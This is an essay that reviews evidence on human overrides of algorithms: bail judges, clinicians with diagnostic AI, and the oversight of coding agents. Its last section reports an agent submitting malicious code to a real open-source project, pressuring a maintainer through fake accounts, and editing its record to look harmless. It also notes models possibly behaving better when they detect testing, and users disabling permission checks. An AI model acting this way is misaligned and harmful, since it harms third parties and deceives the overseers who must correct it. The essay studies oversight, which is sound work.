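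The other 10% of judges, about six people, did better than the algorithm, though the margin of error ranges from almost none to about a fifth of the judges. But luck does not explain the differences between judges. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. When a judge's earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate one point further above the algorithm's, the rate in the later cases was on average 0.69 points further above it.

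Judges might also have had goals other than reducing misconduct. The law in this city allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct, but they may worry more about violence than about missed court dates, or care about racial fairness. The results barely changed when the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants who posed the same risk.

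### What the better judges did differently

The researchers had too few cases to identify the best judges reliably, so they compared judges who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm with all the rest. The misconduct rate was 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's in the first group and 1.5 points below it in the second.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores. Experience, political affiliation, a law degree and a past career as a prosecutor made no significant difference. Former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group, but with so few judges and so many traits to test, that could be a coincidence.

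The groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues trained a separate model to predict each group's decisions from the facts in the risk score. The two models did about equally well, and both were slightly less accurate than the algorithm. The stronger judges did better than the model of their own decisions, so the other information they used was probably helping them. The weaker judges did worse than the model of theirs, just as the clinicians in Goldberg's study did worse than equations fitted to their own judgments.

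The weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone or lived out of state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were also more lenient than the stronger judges towards people accused of violence against an adult, although that charge did predict it. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones put less weight on race and more on mental health, drug use and money.

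Weaker judges also reacted more to shocking cases. In the four shifts after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, weaker judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer of their other defendants, while stronger judges hardly changed. The difference between the groups is close to what chance could produce. Across all judges, almost all of the drop was among non-white defendants. Release rates soon recovered, and the extra detentions did not noticeably reduce the misconduct rate. After such a case, a judge may have a strong hunch that the next defendant is dangerous because of what someone else did.

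The stronger judges also set different conditions for release, which may explain part of their success. They demanded money less often and more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems, which might itself prevent misconduct. If so, these judges did better partly by making releases safer, not only by spotting risk, and a court could copy their conditions without giving anyone more freedom to override recommendations.

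### Recommendations as protection from blame

A recommendation can change a judge's decision without giving the judge any new information. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines about 131,000 cases in Kentucky, where judges decided bail after a short phone call with a court officer. Officers already had a risk level of low, moderate or high for each defendant. In June 2011, a new law introduced a recommendation of release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Officers kept calculating risk the same way. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

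Before the law took effect, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. That share rose by about 15 percentage points afterwards, but there was no similar rise for high-risk defendants.

Albright also looked at borderline cases. A score of 13 counted as moderate and came with the new recommendation, while 14 counted as high and did not. The gap in lenient decisions between the two sides of that line was 6.5 percentage points before the law and 12.7 points afterwards, so the recommendation seems to have added about 6 points to a base of 16%. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had not done before. After allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases.

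Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would face for a mistake. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the law recommended release. Under the formula for the override threshold, a judge who expects equal blame for wrongly releasing someone and for wrongly demanding bail will demand bail if the chance of misconduct is above 50%. If a recommendation to release halves the blame for a wrong release, the threshold rises to 1/(0.5 + 1), or 67%. The judge now needs a stronger hunch to demand bail, even though the harm to a victim is the same.

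Fear of blame can also push judges towards detention. Albright describes a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill. Critics pointed out that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Fear of blame would explain this, but so would a wish to look tough.

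The Kentucky results rule out the idea that recommendations matter only because they convey a prediction. They don't establish that blame was the reason, because judges may also have felt obliged to do what the legislature wanted. The rise in lenient decisions also doesn't show that the decisions improved. But if Albright is right, a low override rate may partly reflect how well a recommendation protects operators from blame. An operator who privately doubts the AI may accept its answer because they won't be fired for following it.

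### A trial in which the judge did better than the tool

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases. In about half of them, chosen at random, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on age and criminal history. The tool recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release on a promise to return to court.

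Random assignment gets around selective labels in a different way. Nobody can count the defendants on whom judges imposed cash bail needlessly, but the cases where judges see the score and the cases where they don't should contain the same number of harmless defendants. If, per 1,000 cases, judges who see the score release 20 more people who then stay out of trouble, they must have imposed needless bail on 20 fewer, whatever the total number of harmless defendants.

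The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The judge agreed with the tool somewhat more often after seeing its advice, but showed no sign of overriding it more correctly.

When the judge saw the advice, the override rates were close to those in the mid-Atlantic city. The judge overrode 48% of recommendations for cash bail and 11% of those for release, according to counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published in an earlier version of the paper. In the city, the rates were 54% and 12%.

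Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the tool, deciding alone, would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble. They found the same for Llama 3, a language model now several generations old, when they gave it the same facts as the tool.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies appear to conflict mainly because they compared different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only who was better at ranking defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues scored the tool at its own cutoff, which was stricter than the judge's. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and the judge imposed it in about 25%.

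Roughly a quarter of the defendants faced a new arrest, so if a tool had to require bail from 36 of every 100, even perfect foresight would have left about 11 who were burdened but would not have been arrested again. The Dane County tool may have ranked defendants well but done badly because somebody set its cutoff too low. If the tool and the judge had required bail at the same rate, either might have done better.

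Whether the judge or the tool does better also depends on how bad each mistake is relative to the other. Ben-Michael and colleagues found the judge clearly preferable to the tool if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested again. At lower ratios the results were inconclusive, and the tool was not clearly better at any ratio they tried. People who care mainly about preventing crime might therefore reach no firm conclusion from the same data.

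The choice of outcome probably explains little of the difference between the two studies' results. The main Dane County results count only new arrests, while Angelova and colleagues also count missed court dates, but they got similar results for new arrests alone. The tools could matter more, since the mid-Atlantic city built its tool from local records and updated it several times, whereas Dane County used one designed for many places.

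The judges may also have differed in skill. Most judges in the city did worse than the algorithm, but a few did better, and a trial in a single county could easily involve a judge like those few. The Dane County analysis also used interim data from around 40% of the cases enrolled. It therefore shows that handing decisions to a tool can make them harsher, but it doesn't show that judges generally predict misconduct better than algorithms.

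### Overrides by parole officers

Parole officers may get better results from overrides than judges do. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examines 8,352 people on parole in Georgia whose risk scores were next to a cutoff between levels of supervision. Officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended for 1,254 of them and lighter supervision for 941.

After adjustment for differences such as criminal history, people who got stricter supervision than recommended were 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points less likely to be arrested again within three years. Lighter supervision than recommended made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that officers improved on the algorithm, preventing crime when they were stricter and saving effort when they were more lenient. Powell worked for the agency that employs the officers.

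Everyone in the study was free, so the outcome is known for every case, unlike in bail. But nobody knows how the same person would have done under the other level of supervision, and officers did not choose whom to override at random. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers picked riskier people for stricter supervision, so the true benefit should be even larger. Their own figures cast doubt on this, because those people, despite having more violence in their past, were slightly older and had fewer arrests for drugs and property crime, which could make a new arrest less likely.

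Even if stricter supervision caused the drop in reoffending, the officers may not have chosen well. Supervision might reduce reoffending by the same amount for anyone, so overrides chosen at random might have worked equally well. To credit the officers' judgement, we would need to know that the people they picked benefited more than others would have.

### What carries over to other work

It is hard to develop good intuition about bail. Misconduct may come to light long after the decision, and in the mid-Atlantic city the judge who hears about a new arrest is usually not the one who released the defendant. The feedback is also one-sided, because only a release can turn out to be an obvious mistake. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), case-by-case feedback can help people assess both their own accuracy and the AI's, but bail judges rarely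 get it.

Judges in the city also had little chance to learn information the algorithm lacked. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, then saw the defendant by video for less than five minutes, usually without asking a question. Their record is therefore weak evidence about overrides by a nurse who has watched a patient all night, or by a forecaster who sees the next day whether it rained.

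The closest parallels to bail decisions are in fields such as hiring and lending, where nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees. The evidence from medicine is more mixed. Angelova and colleagues also cite work by Abaluck and colleagues, who found that most departures from guidelines for an irregular heart rhythm had no measurable justification. But Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, possibly because they know when the guidelines don't apply.

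Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback about released defendants who got into trouble. This could help judges learn which facts matter, but it would leave out the defendants they detained needlessly, and a judge who saw only failed releases might become harsher. Feedback would be more balanced if it also included released defendants who did well and an estimate of how people like those the judge detained behave when other judges release them.

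The differences between judges suggest that an organisation should give more freedom to people whose overrides have worked. Identifying those people requires a lot of data. The city's judges averaged about 610 cases each and released the defendant in about 500 of them. With a misconduct rate near 15%, chance alone can move a judge's result by about 3 points in either direction, more than the 2.4 points separating the average judge from the algorithm. A hospital with fewer cases per doctor would have even less evidence about each one. It could still find out whether its doctors' overrides help on average if it assigned cases by rota and followed up the patients.

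## Whether overrides still help when the AI is the better judge

Most of the bail judges did worse than an algorithm that only added up points. Current AI is far more capable, so more and more operators will supervise systems that are better judges than they are. Their overrides can still help if the person and the AI together do better than either does alone, which is called complementarity. This is a stricter standard than whether the AI helps the person. If consulting an AI raises a doctor's accuracy from 60% to 75%, but the AI alone would have scored 85%, patients would have done better without the doctor's overrides.

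### What complementarity requires

The person must know the right answer in enough of the cases that the AI gets wrong, and must be able to tell which cases those are. Let x be the share of all cases in which only the person would be right, and y the share in which only the AI would be right. If the person overrides in a fraction s of the x cases and a fraction t of the y cases, then

change in accuracy = s·x − t·y.

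Overrides therefore help only if s/t is greater than y/x. When the operator and the AI are both wrong, an override replaces one wrong answer with another. This formula assumes all mistakes are equally bad. If they are not, the override threshold moves as described earlier.

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, a doctor is right 75% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Only the doctor is right in 7.5% of cases, and only the AI is right in 22.5%. Overrides then improve accuracy only if the doctor is more than three times as likely to override in the first group of cases as in the second. If the AI improves to 98%, the required ratio rises to about 16, and even perfectly chosen overrides would add only 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. The real figures are probably worse for the doctor, because cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for a person too.

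### A hundred experiments on people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

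| Performance of people and AI together | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Compared with people alone, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Compared with the AI alone, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

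In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The loss in the last row therefore came mostly from people who rejected good answers more often than they corrected bad ones.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They point to an experiment that kept the set-up and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks.

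| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The same skill at choosing when to override can help in one task and hurt in another, which could explain part of this pattern. Suppose that in both tasks people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, and that people overrode the AI in 80% of the cases where only they were right and 40% of those where only the AI was right. People and the AI together would score about 85% on birds, better than either alone, but about 72% on hotel reviews, slightly worse than the AI alone. The participants actually did better than this on birds and worse on hotel reviews, so Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is probably also right.

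The losses came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27), as an operator does when deciding whether to override. For tasks such as writing or making images, the average effect was positive (g = +0.19) but not significantly different from zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

The benchmark is also hard to beat because the analysis picks the better of the human and the AI after seeing their scores, whereas in practice people have to know in advance which is better. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, which re-analysed all 74 papers behind the result, attributes the result to experiments that paid too little attention to how people learn. If so, the losses may partly reflect participants who were new to the AI, and operators with good feedback might do better.

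In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find 420 papers and extract the results. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong, but the pattern matches the earlier analysis, which covered almost entirely different studies.

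Results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task. This fits the formula, since people can't make results worse on the cases the AI handles best if they never see those cases, but the studies also differed in other ways.

Complementarity is also easier to achieve when designers plan for it. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review by Hemmer and colleagues in which the person with AI advice did best in only 16 of 53 papers. In McLaughlin and Spiess's own online experiment, each participant made 25 simulated hiring decisions with help from one of several algorithms. The most successful algorithm assumed that people would follow its advice only when they were unsure. Participants who used it outperformed both unaided people and the best algorithm alone. Most AI systems are instead built to be as accurate as possible on their own.

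### Clinicians with AI advice

Liu and colleagues' 2025 review of 52 clinical studies reached much the same result. According to the abstract in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, AI can improve clinicians' performance, but the two together rarely outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they had to judge the case first, which is consistent with the failure of cognitive forcing in the heart-sound experiment.

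In a 2023 experiment, Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises the two mistakes they identified, neither of which better AI would fix. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own, like the doctor who counted a patient's smoking twice.

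Even so, doctors often know things that AI gets wrong. ScienceBlog's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Medical Diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses by physicians and five language models on over 2,100 written cases. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* explains that groups with both people and AI were the most accurate because the two made different kinds of error. But these groups combined diagnoses from several people and several models, rather than letting one doctor override an AI. Doctors may therefore have useful knowledge that individual overrides fail to capture.

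Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, in *Five Degrees of Separation*, tested a way to use that knowledge without showing doctors the AI's answer, so that it can't distort their readings. If the AI disagrees with the first doctor, a second doctor reads the case, and the majority decides. This arrangement was the most accurate for knee or spine images and endoscopy, at 85% to 89%, but the usual arrangement was better for heart tracings, at 82%.

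### A system that outscored physicians

In October 2026, the journal *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that Microsoft AI announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system runs several AI agents as a panel of doctors who question the patient, order tests and debate possible diagnoses. The researchers gave MAI-DxO and individual physicians simulated cases in which they had to ask for each piece of information. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the results.

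| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians were generalists. According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), hospitals normally send cases as hard as those in the first row to specialists or teams, and the study included neither. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison and so a better guide to what overrides would do.

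Suppose physicians override the AI's answer in 20 of every 100 emergency cases. If they choose the 20 without regard to where the AI errs, the AI would have been right in 16 of them and the physicians will be right in about 9, so accuracy falls from 80% to about 73%. The table shows what happens if they choose better.

| AI errors among the 20 replaced answers | Right answers lost | Right answers gained | Final accuracy |
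|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (chosen without regard to errors) | 16 | 9.4 | 73.4% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.4 | 79.4% |
| 12 | 8 | 9.4 | 81.4% |
| 20 (every error the AI makes) | 0 | 9.4 | 89.4% |

Even if the AI were wrong in half the cases physicians overrode, their overrides would still lower accuracy slightly, because they would often replace one wrong diagnosis with another.

These figures assume that the scores from the simulation hold in practice, that all errors are equally bad, and that physicians are right in 47% of the cases they take over, regardless of which cases those are. The 47% probably overstates their accuracy in cases the AI gets wrong. If physicians were right in only 5 of the 20, even 12 well-aimed overrides would reduce accuracy to 77%. But a physician who has read the AI's reasoning might do better than one working alone, and so might a specialist.

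Another study in Science, from April 2026, used records of real patients. Hoodline (2026) reports that o1-preview, a much older OpenAI model, gave the exact or a very close diagnosis for 67% of 76 emergency patients at triage, compared with 55% and 50% for two physicians. The graders did not know which answers came from the AI. Its lead over the better physician was about nine patients, and it shrank as more information was added to the record.

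### The argument that oversight makes care worse

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, argues that physicians who check a superior AI's decisions are likely to make them worse. Its authors are Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser; Abe Baker-Butler; Neal Khosla; and Vinod Khosla. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai Health and OpenAI, so both could profit if AI took over physicians' work.

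Emanuel and colleagues claim that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and physicians lose skills by relying on it. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it will also be better than the two together. They predict that AI will be ready to work without supervision in some areas of medicine by 2030.

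Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the essay's evidence. In one study, a language model put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In a 2023 randomised trial, patients with diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The essay relies on the meta-analysis of 106 experiments and the review of 52 clinical studies for the effect of oversight itself.

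It argues that physicians would do harm because they distrust algorithms and are losing their skills. Neither reason is well established. Experiments on algorithm aversion have had conflicting results, and the evidence for deskilling among experienced doctors comes mainly from the Polish colonoscopy study. But the argument doesn't depend on either reason, because when an AI is much better, a physician with good intentions and intact skills may still override too many right answers.

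The essay also compares medicine with chess, in which the best programs now beat teams of people and programs. But a physician may have information that the AI lacks, while a chess player sees the same board as the program.

The meta-analysis also supports the conclusion less firmly than it seems to. People in those experiments could usually change any answer, so the results show that unrestricted overriding worsens performance when the AI is better, but not that every form of oversight does. Vaccaro and colleagues call for better ways to divide the work between people and AI, and they don't conclude that combining the two is a bad idea.

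### Replies to the essay

One objection is that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, as Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji argues that doing better on a measurable step does not necessarily make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where AI advice improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure.

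The Kenyan trial is a good reason to measure patients' health, but it tested clinicians using AI, so it can't show that AI alone would have failed too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than what happened to patients. Nobody has shown that physicians' oversight of a superior AI makes patients healthier, either.

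A second objection concerns unusual patients. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that AI is reliable only for common conditions that are well represented in its training data. They cite software for reading wrist X-rays that failed on children, whose growing bones look different. Overall accuracy can stay high despite such a failure. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients are unusual, and the AI correctly diagnoses only 40% of them but 96% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is still about 95%. If physicians take over only the unusual cases and get 70% of them right, overall accuracy rises by just 0.6 percentage points, but those patients' chance of a correct diagnosis rises from 40% to 70%.

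The MAI-DxO results suggest that a case should not count as unusual just because it is rare or difficult. The system outscored physicians by 47 points on the very hard cases and by 33 points on the typical ones. Generalists may be especially weak on rare diseases because they seldom see them, while a language model has read about them. A better reason to involve a physician is that the patient belongs to a group for which the AI has a poor record or none. Toma and Yusupov suggest using separate software to flag patients who differ from those in the training data, so physicians would not have to rely on a hunch to find them.

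The third objection is about responsibility. The American College of Physicians holds that AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making", and the American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to emphasise that AI assists physicians. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Axios, 2026), the association's chief executive, John Whyte, said that "physicians have to be in the loop" and doubted that people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Both organisations also have a stake in the outcome, because they represent physicians, whose work could be affected.

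Patients may reasonably want a person to be responsible for their care, even if that makes decisions somewhat less accurate. But a hospital or physician can be responsible for an AI's results without approving each one, as a laboratory director is responsible for blood tests. According to epocrates, regulation and liability currently assume a supervising human, and insurers have no way to pay for care without a clinician. Those rules explain why physicians will stay involved for now, but they aren't evidence that physicians' overrides help.

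Liability could defeat the purpose of having doctors supervise an AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with an AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who fears this may accept an answer that looks wrong, since agreeing with the AI may protect the doctor from blame, as following a recommendation may protect a bail judge. The doctor would then be legally responsible but reluctant to intervene.

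### Ordinary decisions and rare failures

The two sides often have different jobs in mind for the physician. One is to correct the mistakes that even a well-functioning AI makes in ordinary decisions. The other is to catch rare failures, such as a software fault that gives every patient the wrong result.

The meta-analyses, the radiology experiment and the MAI-DxO scores suggest that, in ordinary decisions, a physician should seldom replace the answer of a much better AI without a specific reason, such as a fact the AI lacked. They contain little evidence about rare failures, because few experiments are large enough to include one. If a fault affects one patient in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that it will not appear in a set of 304 cases, and if it does appear, it will look like any other wrong answer.

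Even so, the possibility of a rare failure does not justify overriding ordinary decisions freely. Suppose an AI handles 100 cases a day with 95% accuracy, except on one day in 1,000, when a fault cuts its accuracy to 40%. The fault causes 55 extra errors. If physicians' everyday overrides lower accuracy by one percentage point, they cause about 1,000 extra errors over those 1,000 days. Even if the physicians corrected all 55 errors from the fault, their overrides would do more harm than good unless those errors were at least about 18 times as harmful as the ones the overrides caused. Physicians could avoid most of that harm by accepting the AI's ordinary answers and raising an alarm when something seems badly wrong.

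It is unclear how well they would do that. The child-welfare screeners were less likely to follow faulty scores, but few participants in the heart-sound experiment noticed the AI's decline. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports some encouraging results from routine hospital work. Radiologists looking for blood clots in the lungs accepted the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones. Later scans were more likely to support them when they overrode a negative result than when they overrode a positive one, though they may have overridden negative results only when the clot was obvious. The study is useful evidence about single missed diagnoses, but it does not show whether radiologists would notice if a system started to miss many.

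Giving physicians only the second job could also make them worse at it. Toma and Yusupov warn, as Bainbridge did, that people lose expertise when automation takes over the routine cases.

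## Whether people can judge when to stop an AI agent

A physician reviewing an AI's diagnosis judges one answer, and nothing happens until someone acts on it. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps by itself. A coding agent, for example, may read files, run commands, install software and test the result. Its overseer can refuse a single step or stop the whole task.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains why judging when to stop an agent is harder than judging a single output. Agents take steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, and some steps, such as deleting files or publishing private data, do irreversible damage. The overseer is often also the user, who wants the task finished. Much of the overseer's evidence comes from the agent's own plans and reports, which can misdescribe what it did or conceal a failure.

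Small risks also add up. If one action in 10,000 would do serious harm, approving any single action is nearly always right. But an agent that takes 200 actions per task will attempt a harmful one in about 2% of tasks.

### How often users approve and interrupt

Some of the most detailed usage data comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. For a long time, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each command or file change. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. About 62% of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

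The 97% approval rate doesn't show whether people were paying attention, because approving that many requests could be right if nearly all the commands were harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the high rate to "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Users rejected the agent's plans much more often, 39% of the time. But they know what they want the agent to achieve, so they can reject a plan without finding an error in it, whereas they may have little idea what a long command will do. Approving a plan also doesn't check the actions that follow. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

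An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that experienced users let Claude Code run without step-by-step approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. According to Blockchain News, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and interrupted in about 5% of turns. By about 750 sessions, those figures had risen to more than 40% of sessions and about 9% of turns.

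Experienced users may have learned to watch for trouble instead of checking every step. But users who approve each step have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad step when asked. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces the study's text, adds that manual approval was the default, so some of the change may only reflect users adjusting their settings. Users may also interrupt just to add an instruction, and the rates don't show how many interruptions prevented harm.

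### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic also ran an experiment to measure how often people catch a dangerous command. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

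Anthropic tested the same commands on its "auto mode", which replaces most requests for approval with a classifier, software that sorts actions into safe and risky.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier blocked 89.0% of the commands. Adding the testers' rejections would have raised the total only to 89.6%, because testers rejected just 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

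Anthropic has a commercial interest in letting its agent run for longer. The testers had none of their own work at risk, and developers protecting their own systems might check requests more carefully. Testers who got through more than 50 requests may also have clicked faster from the start, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It found that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode included seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own settings and an AI model graded the harm.

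False alarms are less of a problem here than in bail decisions. Suppose people reject 13.6% of dangerous commands, like the testers, and 3% of harmless ones, which is roughly how often ordinary users reject requests. The likelihood ratio is about 4.5. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, a rejected command has only about a 1 in 2,200 chance of being dangerous. But if a needless rejection wastes one minute, rejecting is still worthwhile when a dangerous command would set work back by more than about 2,200 minutes, or 37 hours. Losing an important database could easily set it back further.

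An overseer who feels uneasy about a command with serious consequences should therefore usually stop and check. The larger problem is that people rarely feel uneasy when they should. At these rates, someone who spent ten seconds on each request would need about 200 hours to catch one dangerous command.

### Malicious code in a real software project

In July 2026, a human reviewer caught an agent's harmful action. *Incident Report*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, describes a test in which agents had to solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and disabled some safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations.

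In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It then used fake identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The maintainer could examine the proposed code and the public discussion of it. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, which was a safer test than reading the agent's explanation. When someone challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so a later reviewer would have seen different evidence.

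AISI credits good security practice, human judgement and caution about AI-generated code. It does not explain in its report what first made the maintainer suspicious, so we can't tell whether the refusal began with a hunch. Spotting the attack may not have required experience with AI agents. iTnews' *How a Texas student blew the whistle* reports that a student who spotted it learned only later that he had been arguing with an AI agent, not a human hacker.

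We can learn very little from this catch about how often reviewers would catch similar code. One catch in one attempt is compatible with any catch rate from 2.5% to 100% (95% confidence interval), including the 13.6% rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands. We are also more likely to hear about attacks that someone caught than about those that everyone missed. And, as in Petrov's case, someone who rejected everything would also have been right.

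The people who could have shut the agent down were not watching it closely. The unauthorised activity took place between 25 and 28 July, and AISI's staff discovered it when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. They ended all the runs within an hour. AISI concluded that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" because the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier.

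### Whether overseers can develop good intuition

Accurate intuition requires cues with a stable relation to outcomes, but agents' behaviour can change with each release. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs. Newer Anthropic models began the same attack far less often in replays, according to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026). But *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

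An overseer who has learned when to trust one model may therefore misjudge the next. Even tests may not show whether behaviour has improved or worsened. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer Anthropic models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. If they detected the test, the improvement may not extend to real work.

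Some cues, such as the commands an agent runs, are more stable. A command that deletes a database has the same effect whichever model runs it, so an overseer who understands commands has better evidence than one who relies on a feel for the agent. The agent's stated reasons are less dependable. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were not real people. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results.

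An agent's explanation is more useful if the overseer can check it. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that agents record what would have led them to make each important choice differently. Suppose an agent combines two versions of a file and reports only that it kept the newer one. The overseer can approve or object, but the report gives no reason the overseer could check. If the agent adds that the older version relied on a component that no longer exists, the overseer can look for that component. Lumbroso illustrates the idea mainly with personal projects, not controlled tests, so it is unclear how well such records would expose a misleading agent.

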